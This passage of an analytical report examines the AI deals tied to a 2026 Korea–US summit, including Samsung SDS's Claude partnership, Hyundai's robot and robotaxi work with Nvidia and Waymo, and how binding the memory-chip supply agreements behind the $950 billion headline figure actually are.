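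*막대한 AI 인프라 투자 규모…GSMA가 SKT 주목한 이유* (박, 2026) reports that the GSMA, the international association of mobile operators, has highlighted SK Telecom's approach of using outside capital while keeping control of the business. Keeping control may be difficult if others provide most of the money. SK Telecom could copy Naver and run the site while an investor owns the GPUs. The investor would then also bear the loss in the machines' value each time Nvidia releases a new generation. Digital Today lists this depreciation among the main difficulties of a gigawatt-scale AI factory, along with power supply, construction costs and keeping the machines busy.

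Park conceded that SK Telecom's own spending would have to rise even with outside funding. For that reason, the company is reviewing how much it pays shareholders and plans to announce a new policy before it sets the dividend for the first quarter of 2027. By then it may also know whether any of the three or four operators will sign.

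## AI services, robots and self-driving cars

The other agreements from Lee's visit to San Francisco are not part of the $950 billion, and most have no stated value. Under them, Samsung SDS will sell Anthropic's Claude models to Korean businesses, Nvidia will work with Hyundai on robots and cars, and Hyundai will build robotaxis for Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent. Samsung's use of Claude and Hyundai's work for Waymo, which were the furthest along by early December 2026, had both started before the summit.

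| Agreement | Stated value | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung SDS, Anthropic | None | Claude available to about 70,000 Samsung employees; higher partner status since September |
| Hyundai, Nvidia: shared research robot | None | In development in July |
| Hyundai, Nvidia: driving computers | None | Driver assistance system expected in 2028 |
| Hyundai, Waymo | None at the summit; reportedly $2.5 billion | Main deliveries due to start in December |
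| Nvidia, KAIST: joint laboratory | $300 million | Announced in July |
| Nvidia, KAIST and Seoul National University: technology centers | None | Planned in July |
| National Pension Service, six US venture capital firms | None | Memorandums signed in July, investment plan still to be written |

### Claude for Samsung and its customers

Samsung SDS sets up and runs computer systems for other Samsung companies and outside customers. Its president, Lee Jun-hee, signed a strategic partnership agreement with Anthropic's Dario Amodei at The Midway, Edaily reports. The two companies will market Claude together in South Korea and run trial projects with potential customers. They also plan to invest jointly in new business, but Samsung SDS gave no amount when it announced the agreement. The partnership is separate from Anthropic's data center plans with SK Telecom.

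Samsung SDS plans to train "Applied AI Engineers" to help businesses use Claude, from planning to technical support. A Korean insurer, for example, could buy access to Claude without Samsung SDS, but using it to process claims is harder, because someone has to connect it to the insurer's records, limit what each employee can see through it and measure how often it makes mistakes.

By the time of the agreement, the company was already providing Claude Enterprise, the version for large organizations, to about 70,000 employees at 20 Samsung affiliates. This follows its "Client Zero" approach of trying new technology inside the company before selling it to others.

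In the first weeks, Samsung SDS employees exchanged more than a million messages with Claude. If 10,000 people took part, that is about 100 messages each, perhaps half of them Claude's replies. Nearly half of the active users adopted Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which suggests they were using it for real work. But an IT company employs many programmers, so the share using Claude Code will probably be lower at an affiliate that sells insurance or builds ships.

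Neither company has published a price. Even at a generous guess of $100 per employee per month, 70,000 licenses would cost $84 million a year, about 0.2% of the $40 billion a year that Samsung Electronics expects from Broadcom.

Anthropic also has to compete for these users. Samsung SDS offers Samsung affiliates ChatGPT and Google's Gemini too, according to Edaily. In its second-quarter results, Samsung SDS (2026) mentioned a framework for working with three leading AI companies.

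In September, Samsung SDS became the first Korean company to reach the "Select" tier of Anthropic's partner network, according to *Samsung SDS joins Anthropic's Claude Partner Network as Select-tier partner* (Lee, 2026). *삼성SDS,앤트로픽 'CPN' 셀렉트 티어 파트너 획득…국내 최초* (강, 2026) reports that the company could already supply Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models. The new status should make it easier to win customers. At that point, Samsung SDS was still describing joint marketing, trial projects and engineer training as plans.

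### A shared robot for universities and startups

Hyundai Motor Group and Nvidia are developing a "robot reference platform", a standard research robot with matching software. Without one, a university group studying how robots learn to pick things up may spend months choosing motors, cameras and a computer and getting them to work together. Another group with a different robot can't easily run its software or check its results. With a common design, both groups could start from the same machine.

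Hyundai Motor Group (2026) plans to provide the robots to universities, research institutes and startups. In July, it did not specify whether they would be humanoids, arms or wheeled robots, what they would cost or when the first ones would arrive. The companies also haven't published how they will divide the work. Hyundai, which owns the American robot maker Boston Dynamics, would presumably supply the body, and Nvidia the computer and much of the software.

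Helping is useful to Nvidia even if the research robots never make money. Students who learn robotics on its computers will know its software when they start companies or join Hyundai, and switching to another supplier would mean learning new tools.

Hyundai also relies on Google for its most advanced robot, the humanoid Atlas. Boston Dynamics has a partnership with Google DeepMind to make its robots more autonomous. Hyundai plans a US factory that could make up to 30,000 robots a year by 2028, and intends to use Atlas first in its own plants, including the one in Georgia.

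Chung Euisun also used the summit to present Hyundai's planned investments in South Korea. These include about 9 trillion won ($6.2 billion at the July exchange rate) for data centers, robot factories and hydrogen projects at Saemangeum, on the west coast. One of the factories would also build robots for smaller companies that lack manufacturing experience. Hyundai would invest another 42 trillion won ($29 billion) in the southeast over ten years. This is Hyundai's own spending plan and does not bind any American company.

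### Nvidia's computer in Hyundai's cars

Hyundai will use Nvidia's DRIVE Hyperion, a standard set of equipment for self-driving cars. Its central part is DRIVE AGX, a computer that combines the signals from a car's sensors, identifies what is around the car and determines how to steer and brake. Nvidia also provides the operating system and a plan for the sensors.

NVIDIA (2026) had already announced this collaboration in March. In some Hyundai and Kia models, the computer would run "Level 2+" systems, which steer, brake and accelerate while the driver keeps watching the road. Motional, a self-driving company whose largest shareholder is Hyundai, would use Nvidia's technology to develop "Level 4" robotaxis, which drive without human help within a defined area.

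Hyundai expects to introduce its Level 2+ system in 2028, according to 新浪汽车's *基于艾尼氪5打造，现代2026Q4交付首批Waymo自动驾驶出租车* (2026), which relays a Carscoops report on Hyundai's investor day in August. The system will use Atria AI, driving software that Hyundai planned to begin deploying by the end of 2026. So Hyundai does not seem to be relying entirely on Nvidia.

Hyundai also plans to standardize its sensors around Nvidia's equipment, so that Hyundai, Kia and Motional can share the data their cars collect. Shared sensors could matter more than the computer itself, because software trained on pictures from one camera often does worse with a camera that has a different lens or sits higher on the car. If a Kia and a Motional taxi carry the same sensors, data that one records at an unusual junction can help train the other's software.

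Motional started carrying Uber passengers in Las Vegas without a safety operator on December 2, iNews24 reports. It uses the Ioniq 5, an electric Hyundai. These cars are weak evidence for the Nvidia agreement, because Motional was already running a pilot with Ioniq 5s in March, when Nvidia announced the agreement.

### Hyundai as Waymo's contract manufacturer

Hyundai's "autonomous vehicle foundry" builds cars for companies that develop self-driving technology but have no car factories. The name comes from chip foundries, which make chips their customers design, although Waymo is buying a modified version of a car that Hyundai designed. Hyundai announced the business in August 2024, and Waymo became its first customer that October, according to KED Global.

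Hyundai makes the Ioniq 5 for Waymo at its factory in Georgia, with backup systems for steering, braking, power and communications. A robotaxi needs these backups because it may have nobody in the driver's seat to turn the wheel if the power steering fails. It also needs powered doors, because a passenger who leaves one open could otherwise strand the car.

Waymo supplies the driving system, including its sensors, computer and software, installs it in the cars at a plant in Arizona, and runs them in its own taxi service. Hyundai is therefore paid for building cars, while Waymo keeps the fares and takes on most of the risk that the technology won't work well enough.

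The companies gave no value for the partnership at the summit. In February, S&P Global's *Hyundai to supply Waymo with 50,000 Ioniq 5 autonomous vehicles by 2028* cited a report that the deal could be worth $2.5 billion, or $50,000 per car. That would be about a quarter of one percent of the $950 billion chip total.

Popa (2026) reports in *Hyundai's answer to the EV slowdown* that Hyundai's chief executive, José Muñoz, has confirmed only "tens of thousands" of cars. Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in September, so 50,000 more would make its fleet more than 13 times as large. If regular deliveries start in December 2026 and continue to the end of 2028, Hyundai would have to deliver about 2,000 cars a month. Waymo would also have to equip them at that pace and find enough passengers, which may be harder than building the cars.

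Muñoz has given different accounts of when deliveries began:

| Date in 2026 | What Hyundai or Muñoz said |
|---|---|
| August | Deliveries of Georgia-built cars would start in the fourth quarter |
| October 1 | Deliveries had started "this quarter" |
| November 17 | Hyundai would supply the cars in December |

iNews24 reported the October statement, which Muñoz made on the first day of the fourth quarter. He may have meant a small batch or test cars. The November statement, reported by 김 (2026), in *호세 무뇨스 현대차 CEO “웨이모에 아이오닉 5 내달 공급…해외 수출도*, is about cars meant specifically for use as robotaxis. The main deliveries therefore probably had not begun before December, and Waymo still has to fit its equipment before the cars can carry passengers.

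In September, Muñoz also said the robotaxi manufacturing business was already profitable. That is hard to judge from outside, because the main deliveries to Waymo were still ahead and Hyundai also builds Ioniq 5s for Motional, its own affiliate. He has a clear reason to want the work, because US demand for electric cars has weakened since the federal tax credit ended, and Waymo's order would help keep the Georgia factory busy.

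A car built in Georgia lets Waymo avoid the tariff problem it has with its other new robotaxi, the Ojai. The Chinese company Zeekr makes the Ojai's body in China and ships it to Arizona as a stripped shell to limit the tariff. Popa cites a Morgan Stanley estimate of about $125,000 for a finished Ojai. If a finished Ioniq 5 costs about the same, Hyundai would receive around 40% of the total, and the rest would pay for Waymo's equipment and its installation.

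Muñoz also expects exports, though Europe will be difficult. The only EU-wide approval for fully automated cars is limited to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. Individual countries can approve more, and Waymo is aiming to start in Munich in late 2027 under German rules. Cars exported from Georgia would count as American exports, so South Korea would benefit mainly through Hyundai's profits and any parts it ships to the factory.

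Hyundai also competes with Waymo, which is one of its customers. Waymo already runs robotaxis in Las Vegas, where Hyundai's Motional has just started its driverless service. Hyundai can still sell cars to Waymo if Waymo outcompetes Motional there.

### Nvidia's research centers

On July 23, the day before the summit, Nvidia and KAIST, a leading Korean science and technology university, announced a joint laboratory in Seoul. Its researchers will work on AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, and on models suited to Korea's language and industries. They will build on Nemotron, Nvidia's family of freely available AI models.

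NVIDIA (2026) values the collaboration at $300 million. Of this, $250 million is computing power, spread over five years at $50 million a year. If the laboratory paid the $2.30 to $3.80 per GPU-hour estimated earlier for Naver, $50 million would keep about 1,500 to 2,500 GPUs running around the clock for a year. This is a lot for a university, but at most 2.5% of the 100,000 GPUs planned for Naver's site in Sejong.

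Korean cloud companies that use Nvidia's equipment will supply the computing power, so some of the money may return to Nvidia when those companies buy more GPUs. The other $50 million averages $10 million a year. Nvidia plans to fund at least ten KAIST researchers a year, offer each an internship, and hire some Korean researchers full time. If the full-time jobs are outside South Korea, they could work against KAIST's hope of keeping talent in the country.

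When KAIST announced the laboratory, its future head, Hyunwoo Kim, had not yet joined the university. According to KAIST (2026), Nvidia is planning a second center with the university's mechanical engineers, where researchers will develop a model of how people move. The model could help humanoid robots copy human movements. A third center, at Seoul National University, would cover subjects from large AI models to their use in science. In July, Nvidia described the second and third centers as plans and gave no budget or opening date for either.

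### The pension fund and Silicon Valley

South Korea's National Pension Service signed its memorandums on July 25 with Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia Capital, Khosla Ventures, General Catalyst, New Enterprise Associates and Lightspeed Venture Partners, which together manage about $300 billion. The memorandums set no investment amount. The pension fund still had to write a detailed plan for investing in foreign venture capital firms, according to Wowtale's *Silicon Valley’s Top VCs Gather with President Lee* (2026).

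The government presented the agreements as a way to attract foreign money to Korean startups. *Government Strengthens Investment Cooperation With Silicon Valley VCs... Supports K-Startups' Global Expansion* (Jung, 2026) reports that the ministry for small businesses and startups also hopes they will help Korean companies expand abroad. But when a pension fund works with a venture capital firm, it normally gives the firm money to invest. If the National Pension Service puts $100 million into an American fund that invests 2% of its money in South Korea, only $2 million comes back to Korean startups.

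The firms may invest more than that as they get to know the country. Andreessen Horowitz has opened an office in South Korea and invested in more than 20 Korean companies, and New Enterprise Associates has backed the Korean startup Twelve Labs. Both firms made these investments without a memorandum. Better access to successful American funds may be the more valuable part for the pension fund, since the best ones often turn investors away.

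## How much of the total is binding

Most of the $950 billion was a statement of intent when the companies announced it. Samsung and Broadcom had signed a memorandum of understanding, and SK and Nvidia had signed letters of intent. SK hynix has since disclosed long-term agreements with 14 customers, probably including Nvidia and Microsoft, so part of SK's $750 billion is now much firmer. But SK hynix hasn't named the customers or disclosed the value of their orders, and Samsung has announced no firm order from Broadcom.

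### Orders for chips, not investment

At his briefing the day after the summit, Kim Yong-beom, the presidential policy chief, called the chip agreements "advance orders for memory chips" and said, "This is not an investment." The Korea Herald published both remarks under a headline about Lee's visit turning the three megaprojects "into global investment", so readers could easily have thought the chip agreements were investments.

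Kim was right about the chips. An investor pays for something that should earn money later, such as a factory or shares in a company. Nvidia would buy memory from SK hynix to put into its own products, and would own no part of the factory that made it.

SK hynix will use some of its revenue to build factories, but that is its own investment. Its planned equipment spending for 2026, roughly $33 billion, is also only about a fifth of the $150 billion a year in sales that the partnerships would bring in.

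Advance payments are a borderline case. In July, Samsung described five-year agreements under which customers make large prepayments. A customer that pays long before delivery is in effect lending the memory maker money to expand, but is repaid in chips and receives no interest or dividends.

Any data centers in SK's share of the total would be investment in the ordinary sense, but SK Telecom and its backers would be the investors. The $950 billion does not include Nvidia's $1 billion investment in Naver shares or the $880 billion domestic investment plan that South Korea unveiled in June. The Next Web mentions that plan alongside the chip deals, and the two totals are easy to confuse because they are similar.

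### What the companies signed

Kim also called the agreements "commitments". By his account, the American companies had promised to buy the expanded volumes if the Korean companies produced them, and the Korean companies "have won long-term supply contracts". Published descriptions of the three chip deals are weaker than that:

| Deal | Document | Cautious description | Stronger description |
|---|---|---|---|
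| Samsung–Broadcom | Memorandum of understanding | The companies "plan to pursue" memory supply | "Order" and "contract" (Bloomberg) |
| SK–Nvidia | Letters of intent | The companies "announced plans" for a partnership | "Advance contracts" (Kim Yong-beom) |
| SK hynix–Microsoft | Not published | The companies "agreed to pursue" supply | A signed supply agreement (Edaily) |

The $200 billion is the amount Samsung and Broadcom expect their collaboration to be worth, according to the company announcement that StorageNewsletter reproduced. Broadcom has not publicly promised to buy any particular amount.

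The Next Web correctly described the memorandum as "a statement of intent rather than a binding contract", but later in the same article called it a "$200 billion customer commitment". Bloomberg's Kim wrote that Samsung had "won a contract", under a headline that called the deal an order. 조 reported more accurately that the companies had begun talks on a contract.

The Korea Herald's photo caption calls SK and Nvidia's letters of intent a memorandum of understanding, but neither type of document normally obliges a company to buy anything. The companies have not published the letters.

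At the end of the companies' joint release, SK hynix warns readers not to rely on any part of it in connection with "any contract, commitment, or investment decision". The release therefore can't be treated as evidence of a "commitment", the word Kim used. NVIDIA separately warns that results could differ from its expectations for reasons including product defects, changes in law and weak demand for its products. Most company announcements include similar warnings, so these don't suggest that either company privately doubts the deal.

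The release uses somewhat firmer language about memory than about data centers. It refers to an "agreement" that allows Nvidia to secure a stable supply, and the two companies had reached a supply agreement in June. A Korean headline at the time called the June deal a two-year long-term agreement (LTA). If that was accurate, Nvidia may have had a contract for the first two years before it signed the July letters, but not for the remaining three.

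Much less is known about the Microsoft deal. The phrase "agreed to pursue" comes from Akros' *Catalyst event* (2026), a note from a company that runs a stock index containing SK hynix. An index provider is a weak source for the terms of a contract, but the science ministry and The Korea Times used similarly cautious language about the deal.

Earlier reporting by Dataconomy suggests that a firmer Microsoft contract was coming. SK hynix and Microsoft were reportedly finalizing a long-term contract, starting in 2026, for DDR5, the current type of ordinary server memory. It would be worth "tens of trillions" of won and might include a minimum price and prepayments. Even 90 trillion won would be about $62 billion at the July exchange rate, a quarter of the $250 billion that SK has not assigned to Nvidia.

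Kim may have had contracts like these in mind. Five days after the summit, SK hynix announced that it had completed negotiations on long-term agreements with more than ten customers, so Kim's remark about long-term supply contracts was probably true of some of SK hynix's business. He was wrong to apply it to the whole $950 billion, which included a Samsung memorandum not backed by a contract.

### Stock exchange filings

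Companies listed on South Korea's main stock market must disclose any single sale or supply contract worth more than a set share of the previous year's revenue, which is 2.5% for companies as large as Samsung and SK hynix. They must also disclose the cancellation of such a contract.

Samsung's 2025 agreement to make chips for Tesla shows what investors learn from a filing. Samsung's *Single Sale and Supply Contract* (2025) gives the following details:

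| Item | Samsung's filing on the Tesla contract |
|---|---|
| Subject | Contract manufacturing of semiconductors |
| Value | 22.8 trillion won |
| Share of annual revenue | 7.6% |
| Contract date | July 26, 2025 |
| Period | July 24, 2025 to December 31, 2033 |
| Advance payment | None |

The Tesla filing compares the contract's total value over more than eight years with one year of revenue. By the same calculation, a $200 billion contract with Broadcom (about 290 trillion won) would equal 96% of that revenue. Samsung could not treat a binding contract of that size as too small to disclose.

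Press reports on the July chip deals mention no such filing by Samsung or SK hynix. That fits the companies' description of the documents as a memorandum and letters of intent, which are not supply contracts. A filing could still exist, because a company can ask to withhold details for business reasons. Samsung initially withheld Tesla's name, for example, and a contract with an unnamed customer would be hard to connect with the summit.

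A missing filing is also weaker evidence about SK hynix than about Samsung's foundry. SK hynix explains in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026), a document for its US share listing, that it and its customers typically settle quantities and prices at the time of purchase. An agreement that leaves both open has no definite value to compare with the 2.5% threshold. This may be how SK hynix can have many long-term customers without filing a large supply contract for each.

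US filings would not show which deals are binding either. American companies have to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) within four business days when they sign a "material definitive agreement" outside their ordinary business. A nonbinding letter of intent doesn't require this notice, but Nvidia, Broadcom and Microsoft could also sign binding memory contracts without filing one, because buying memory is part of their ordinary business.

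### SK hynix's contracts with 14 customers

The best evidence of binding orders comes from SK hynix's earnings call on October 28. By then, the company had signed long-term supply agreements with 14 customers, according to 권 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "14곳과 장기공급계약…5년 넘는 계약도 요청*. The agreements usually last five years, and the company was discussing extensions with some customers. They cover more than 50% of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028.

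Prices follow the market within a range that SK hynix and each customer agree on. Customers also pay deposits, which SK hynix described as a way to ensure that purchase plans lead to actual orders and shipments. The deposits make these agreements much firmer than a memorandum, but SK hynix has not disclosed how large they are or when a customer would forfeit one.

The agreed price ranges seem to conflict with an earlier report. In July, TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Removes Price Cap in Memory Long-Term Agreements* (2026) relayed a Korean report that the company was adopting contracts without a maximum price. Both could be true, since Song and Choi reported the same month that SK hynix did not use a single pricing structure for all customers. Some contracts may set only a minimum price, while others also set a maximum.

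Even a signed LTA may not bind the customer to its full volume. In *반도체 세상이 끝났는가*, a research note from the Korean broker SK Securities, 한동희 (2026) expects prices to vary with the volume, the share of it that the customer firmly commits to buy, the advance payment and how the contract can be renegotiated. If a customer firmly commits to 70% of an LTA for 100,000 memory modules, only 70,000 are binding. SK hynix has not disclosed whether its figure of more than 50% counts full volumes or only firm commitments.

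### "Sold out" through 2029

SK hynix also told investors that its DRAM and HBM were "effectively sold out" through 2029. That claim includes sales the company has not yet signed, so it is not comparable to the contract figure. According to *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026), SK hynix added the volume under long-term agreements to the volume it was still negotiating and found that the two would use up its production.

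| | Volume under LTAs | "Effectively sold out" |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2027 and 2028 | Through 2029 |
| Share of production | More than 50% of capacity | Practically all DRAM and HBM |
| Basis | Signed agreements | Signed agreements and continuing negotiations |
| Customer deposits | Yes | Only for the signed part |

Management considered the unsigned sales very likely because they reflected customers' specific purchase plans. That judgment is reasonable during a shortage, but customers can still change those plans without breaking a contract.

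According to 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 물량 사실상 완판*, SK hynix wants to use the capacity outside its LTAs flexibly as the market changes. It could not do that if it had already promised every chip, so "sold out" is better understood as a forecast that the company will easily find buyers.

SK hynix put customer requests at more than twice its supply, but those requests may also include duplicates. In a shortage, a cloud company that needs 100,000 modules may ask both SK hynix and Samsung for 100,000, hoping to get half from each. SK hynix warns in its Form F-1 that customers may order in anticipation of shortages and later cancel, delay or reduce purchases. The deposits should discourage this, but customers can ask for more memory without paying one.

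### Is Nvidia one of the 14?

Nvidia is probably one of the 14 customers, but SK hynix has not confirmed it. Money Today (2026) wrote in July that the companies with LTAs "reportedly" included Nvidia and Microsoft. TrendForce wrote that SK hynix's LTA customers were "understood to include" Nvidia. Neither named a source at either company.

The October call left unclear whether Nvidia is one of the 14 customers. Nam (2026), in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*, described all 14 as major global cloud providers, which seems to exclude Nvidia, whose main business is selling chips and systems. But Nam probably simplified the company's wording. According to both 권 and 杨 (2026), in *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元*, SK hynix referred to 14 major customers *including* global cloud providers, so Nvidia could easily be one of the others.

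The evidence of a firm deal is better for 2027. SK hynix has settled that year's HBM terms with its main customers, as 박 reported, and the terms very likely cover Nvidia, the largest of them. But they cover only one year of HBM. At the pace Bernstein estimated for the third quarter, SK hynix's HBM sales to all customers come to about $30 billion a year, or 6–8% of the $400–500 billion of memory that Nvidia plans to buy. HBM sales should be higher in 2027, but even if they doubled, most of Nvidia's planned purchases would fall outside the 2027 terms.

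### Samsung's long-term agreements

Samsung is also signing LTAs, but it has disclosed less about the volume they cover. Edaily reported after the July earnings call that Samsung had completed contracts with its five largest data center customers and was close to finishing five more. The table compares Samsung's agreements with SK hynix's.

| | SK hynix | Samsung |
|---|---|---|
| Customers with signed LTAs, July | More than 10 | 5 |
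| Customers with signed LTAs, October | 14 | 10 |
| Share of capacity under LTAs | More than 50% for 2027 and 2028 | Not published; the target for 2030 is 60–70% |
| Usual length | Five years | Five years, rolling |
| Customer payments | Deposits | Prepayments |

A "rolling" agreement normally moves its end date forward as time passes, so several years of supply stay under contract. By October, some of Samsung's existing customers had nearly agreed on extensions, according to *삼성전자 "메모리 장기공급계약 10곳 완료…추가 10곳 협상 중* (권, 2026). They were asking for more memory than Samsung expected, and Samsung had little left to offer. Phone and car companies also wanted long-term agreements.

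Samsung did not name the ten customers. Broadcom may be among them, but a long-term agreement for memory would still leave the foundry and packaging parts of the $200 billion without a contract.

### A check on the size of the SK partnerships

SK hynix's sales are a rough check on whether the partnerships' $750 billion, or $150 billion a year, is realistic. SK hynix (2026) reported third-quarter revenue of 104.6 trillion won, which is about $315 billion a year when multiplied by four and converted at the exchange rate in Nam's article. The partnerships would account for 48% of that.

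This calculation assumes that the third quarter was typical. It was in fact a record, and 권 and 박 give revenue for the first nine months as 236.5 trillion won, which implies a much lower average for the first half. The next table shows how the result changes:

| Assumption | SK hynix's revenue per year | Share needed for $150 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Third-quarter pace, October exchange rate | $315 billion | 48% |
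| Third-quarter pace, July exchange rate | $289 billion | 52% |
| Average pace of the first nine months of 2026 | $238 billion | 63% |
| Average pace of the first half of 2026 | $199 billion | 75% |
| Third-quarter volumes at half the price | $158 billion | 95% |

If $100 billion of the $750 billion is for data centers, SK hynix needs only $130 billion a year, or 41% of its third-quarter revenue pace. The share is higher if revenue excludes flash storage, which is not the main subject of these deals. DRAM, including HBM, provided 77% of SK hynix's sales in the first quarter. At that proportion, the full $150 billion a year would be 62% of its DRAM revenue.

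So $750 billion is realistic at late-2026 prices, and SK hynix expects sales to rise again in 2027. That figure would look unrealistic if prices halved and customers still had to spend the same amount.

Nvidia's part would be harder to reach. SK hynix's largest customer accounted for 14.8% of revenue in the first quarter of 2026. At the third-quarter sales pace, that share would be about $47 billion a year, roughly half the $80–100 billion that Nvidia's planned purchases would require.

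SK hynix's LTAs are worth roughly $158 billion a year at third-quarter prices and volumes, if they cover half of its capacity and that half earns half of its revenue. That is about $315 billion for 2027 and 2028 together, a third of the $950 billion. But some of this amount may come from customers outside the summit deals, and some may not be firmly committed. The agreements should continue beyond 2028, but SK hynix has not published a contracted share for those years.

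### What happens when memory prices fall

A customer signs a long-term agreement (LTA) during a shortage because it fears running short of memory. If the shortage ends, the contract may force it to pay more than its competitors. Edaily points out that in other industries, a rush to sign such contracts has often been a warning sign of a bubble.

The total can shrink without anyone breaking a contract. Suppose SK's $750 billion is based on a price of $100 per module, and every contract allows prices between $80 and $120. The customers could honor every contract and pay anywhere from $600 billion to $900 billion.

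A deposit keeps a buyer from leaving only while the balance owed is less than the market price. Suppose a buyer has agreed to pay at least $80 per module and has already paid $15 of that as a deposit. If the market price falls to $70, the buyer stays, because the remaining $65 is less than it would pay elsewhere. If the market price falls to $50, the buyer saves $15 per module by giving up the deposit and buying elsewhere.

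If the contract requires the customer to take the full volume, the seller could sue, but it hopes to sell to that customer for decades, so the two more often renegotiate. The customer might get a lower price in exchange for a longer contract, or take delivery a year later. SK hynix would keep the customer but lose some of the revenue it had counted on when it built the factory.

The memory market can change quickly. Prices began falling in the third quarter of 2022, after a year and a half of strong demand, and SK hynix lost 9.1 trillion won in 2023. The company warns in its Form F-1 that key customers "may reduce quantities purchased, delay or cancel purchase orders". The filing is based on first-quarter results and discusses customers in general, so the newer LTAs with deposits may offer better protection, but they have not yet been through a downturn.

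Long-term contracts in the solar industry have failed after a shortage. Hemlock Semiconductor, an American company, signed a series of them to supply the German manufacturer SolarWorld with polysilicon, the raw material for most solar panels. The contracts fixed prices and required SolarWorld to pay for agreed quantities even if it didn't take them. When new Chinese production caused prices to collapse, the companies agreed on a temporary discount but couldn't agree on a lasting one, and Hemlock sued in 2013.

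In 2016, a US court ordered SolarWorld's subsidiary to pay Hemlock nearly $800 million, but SolarWorld filed for insolvency the following year. Hemlock had also built a $1.2 billion plant in Tennessee, which it abandoned before starting production. Nvidia and Microsoft are far richer than SolarWorld was, so SK hynix faces a much smaller risk of a buyer's insolvency. The case is relevant mainly because even a contract with fixed prices and quantities led to renegotiation and then years in court.

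A similar collapse in memory prices looks unlikely before 2028. Samsung told investors in July that new factories take more than three years to start production, so it expected no large increase in supply before then. SK hynix expects the shortage to last until 2030, and argues that each improvement in the manufacturing process adds less output than it used to. Both companies benefit when customers expect a long shortage, but new factories do take that long to build.

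The risk therefore increases in the second half of the five years. If SK's customers spend evenly from July 2026, about $385 billion of the $750 billion will come after 2028. By then more factories should be open, and SK hynix has not disclosed how much of its capacity for those years is under contract. A drop in AI spending could cause the problem sooner, since cloud companies can cut their budgets faster than memory makers can stop building.

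SK hynix could survive a bad year. 杨 reports that at the end of September the company had 98.7 trillion won more in cash than in debt, over ten times its 2023 loss. Some of that will go toward the roughly 100 trillion won it plans to return to shareholders for 2026, which includes 40 trillion won of share purchases it has already completed.

### The status of each deal

The table shows how binding each main agreement is, based on the evidence available in early December 2026. "Contracted" means the companies have signed a binding agreement for the stated project. "Partly contracted" means there is good evidence of firm terms for part of the project. "Intended" covers memorandums, letters of intent and announced plans. "Unknown" means the companies have published too little to tell.

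| Deal | Stated value | Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung–Broadcom | $200 billion | Intended | A memorandum, with no firm order announced since |
| SK hynix–Nvidia, memory | Most of $500 billion | Partly contracted | HBM terms for 2027 almost certainly settled; an LTA reported but not confirmed |
| SK Telecom–Nvidia, data centers | Part of the same $500 billion | Intended | Letters of intent |
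| SK hynix–Microsoft | None | Partly contracted | An LTA reported but not confirmed |
| SK hynix's other customers | None | Unknown | Anthropic says it has a supply deal; other names and all values unpublished |
| SK Telecom–Anthropic | None | Intended | A memorandum |
| SK Telecom–Amazon Web Services, expansion | None | Intended | Discussions, with no signed document announced |
| Naver–Nvidia–Brookfield, first 200 megawatts | $10 billion | Contracted | Brookfield has signed and Nvidia has paid |
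| Naver's expansion to 1 gigawatt | None | Intended | Outside Brookfield's present contract |
| Samsung SDS–Anthropic | None | Partly contracted | Samsung companies already use Claude; joint projects are still plans |
| Hyundai–Waymo | None at the summit | Partly contracted | A customer since 2024; firm volume unpublished |
| Hyundai–Nvidia | None | Unknown | Joint work announced, but not the contract terms |
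| Nvidia–KAIST laboratory | $300 million | Unknown | Funding announced, but not the contract terms |
| National Pension Service–US venture capital firms | None | Intended | Memorandums that set no amount |

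## Earlier AI deals and what was new in July

Many of the projects in the July package predated it, although the dollar figures were new. *Samsung Elec, SK Group seal $950 bln deals* (2026), a Reuters story reprinted by Tuoi Tre News, describes the package as "$950 billion in new AI initiatives". More than half of the total, $500 billion, belongs to a partnership that SK and Nvidia had announced in June without a price. Other parts grew out of deals from 2025. The biggest additions in July were Samsung's agreement with Broadcom and Anthropic's plan for a Korean data center.

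### OpenAI's memory plans

On October 1, 2025, Sam Altman met President Lee and the chairmen of Samsung and SK in Seoul. Samsung and SK hynix signed letters of intent to supply memory for Stargate, OpenAI's program of very large data centers. The figure that drew attention, 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, is about 45 times what equipment suppliers expect SK hynix's P&T6 site to add.

OpenAI (2025) presented this number as a production target for Samsung and SK hynix, while Samsung presented it as a projection of OpenAI's demand, which could reach "up to" that level. If it is a production target, the chipmakers could sell the wafers to anyone, while a demand projection at least suggests that OpenAI would buy them. Neither is an order, and Jie (2026), in *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies*, calls the figure "a production target, not a binding order".

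A year later, OpenAI still had no publicly confirmed order. Altman returned to South Korea at the end of October 2026, spoke to about 50 Samsung executives and had lunch with SK's chairman, Chey Tae-won. Samsung described the visit as an AI seminar, and neither company announced a new memory deal, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung*. OpenAI could still be one of the unnamed customers with long-term agreements. If it isn't, waiting will be expensive. Jie cites a TrendForce forecast that the average HBM price will rise 121% in 2027, partly because customers are moving to the more expensive HBM4.

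OpenAI's Korean data centers have also fallen behind. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed with SK Telecom and three Samsung companies only to explore possible sites. The following February, the science minister told parliament that construction would start in March, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Samsung SDS and SK Telecom set to start building data centres* (2026). SK Telecom told Reuters that its own start date was still under review. The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI Accelerates Collaboration with Samsung and SK* gives an initial size of 20 megawatts for each of two sites, in South Jeolla Province and Pohang. Together they would have less than 1% of the capacity the government announced in July.

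In September, Harrison Kim, the head of OpenAI's Korean office, said at a press conference that the project was taking longer than expected. He explained that the data centers OpenAI needed now were somewhat different from those it had imagined a year earlier, according to 안 (2026), in *삼성·SK와 짓는 '스타게이트 코리아'…오픈AI "예상보다 시간 걸려" [일문일답]*. He mentioned SK Hyper, SK Telecom's new data center company, as one of the partners but gave no site or date. OpenAI may therefore be among the operators SK Hyper was negotiating with in November.

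### Nvidia's 260,000 GPUs

At the end of October 2025, Nvidia announced that South Korea would add more than 260,000 of its GPUs. The buyers were Korean organizations, and NVIDIA (2025) listed five of them. The table adds what later reports show about each.

| Buyer | GPUs planned in October 2025 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Korean government | Over 50,000 | Plan to secure 9,704 in 2026 |
| Samsung Electronics | Over 50,000 | No delivery figures |
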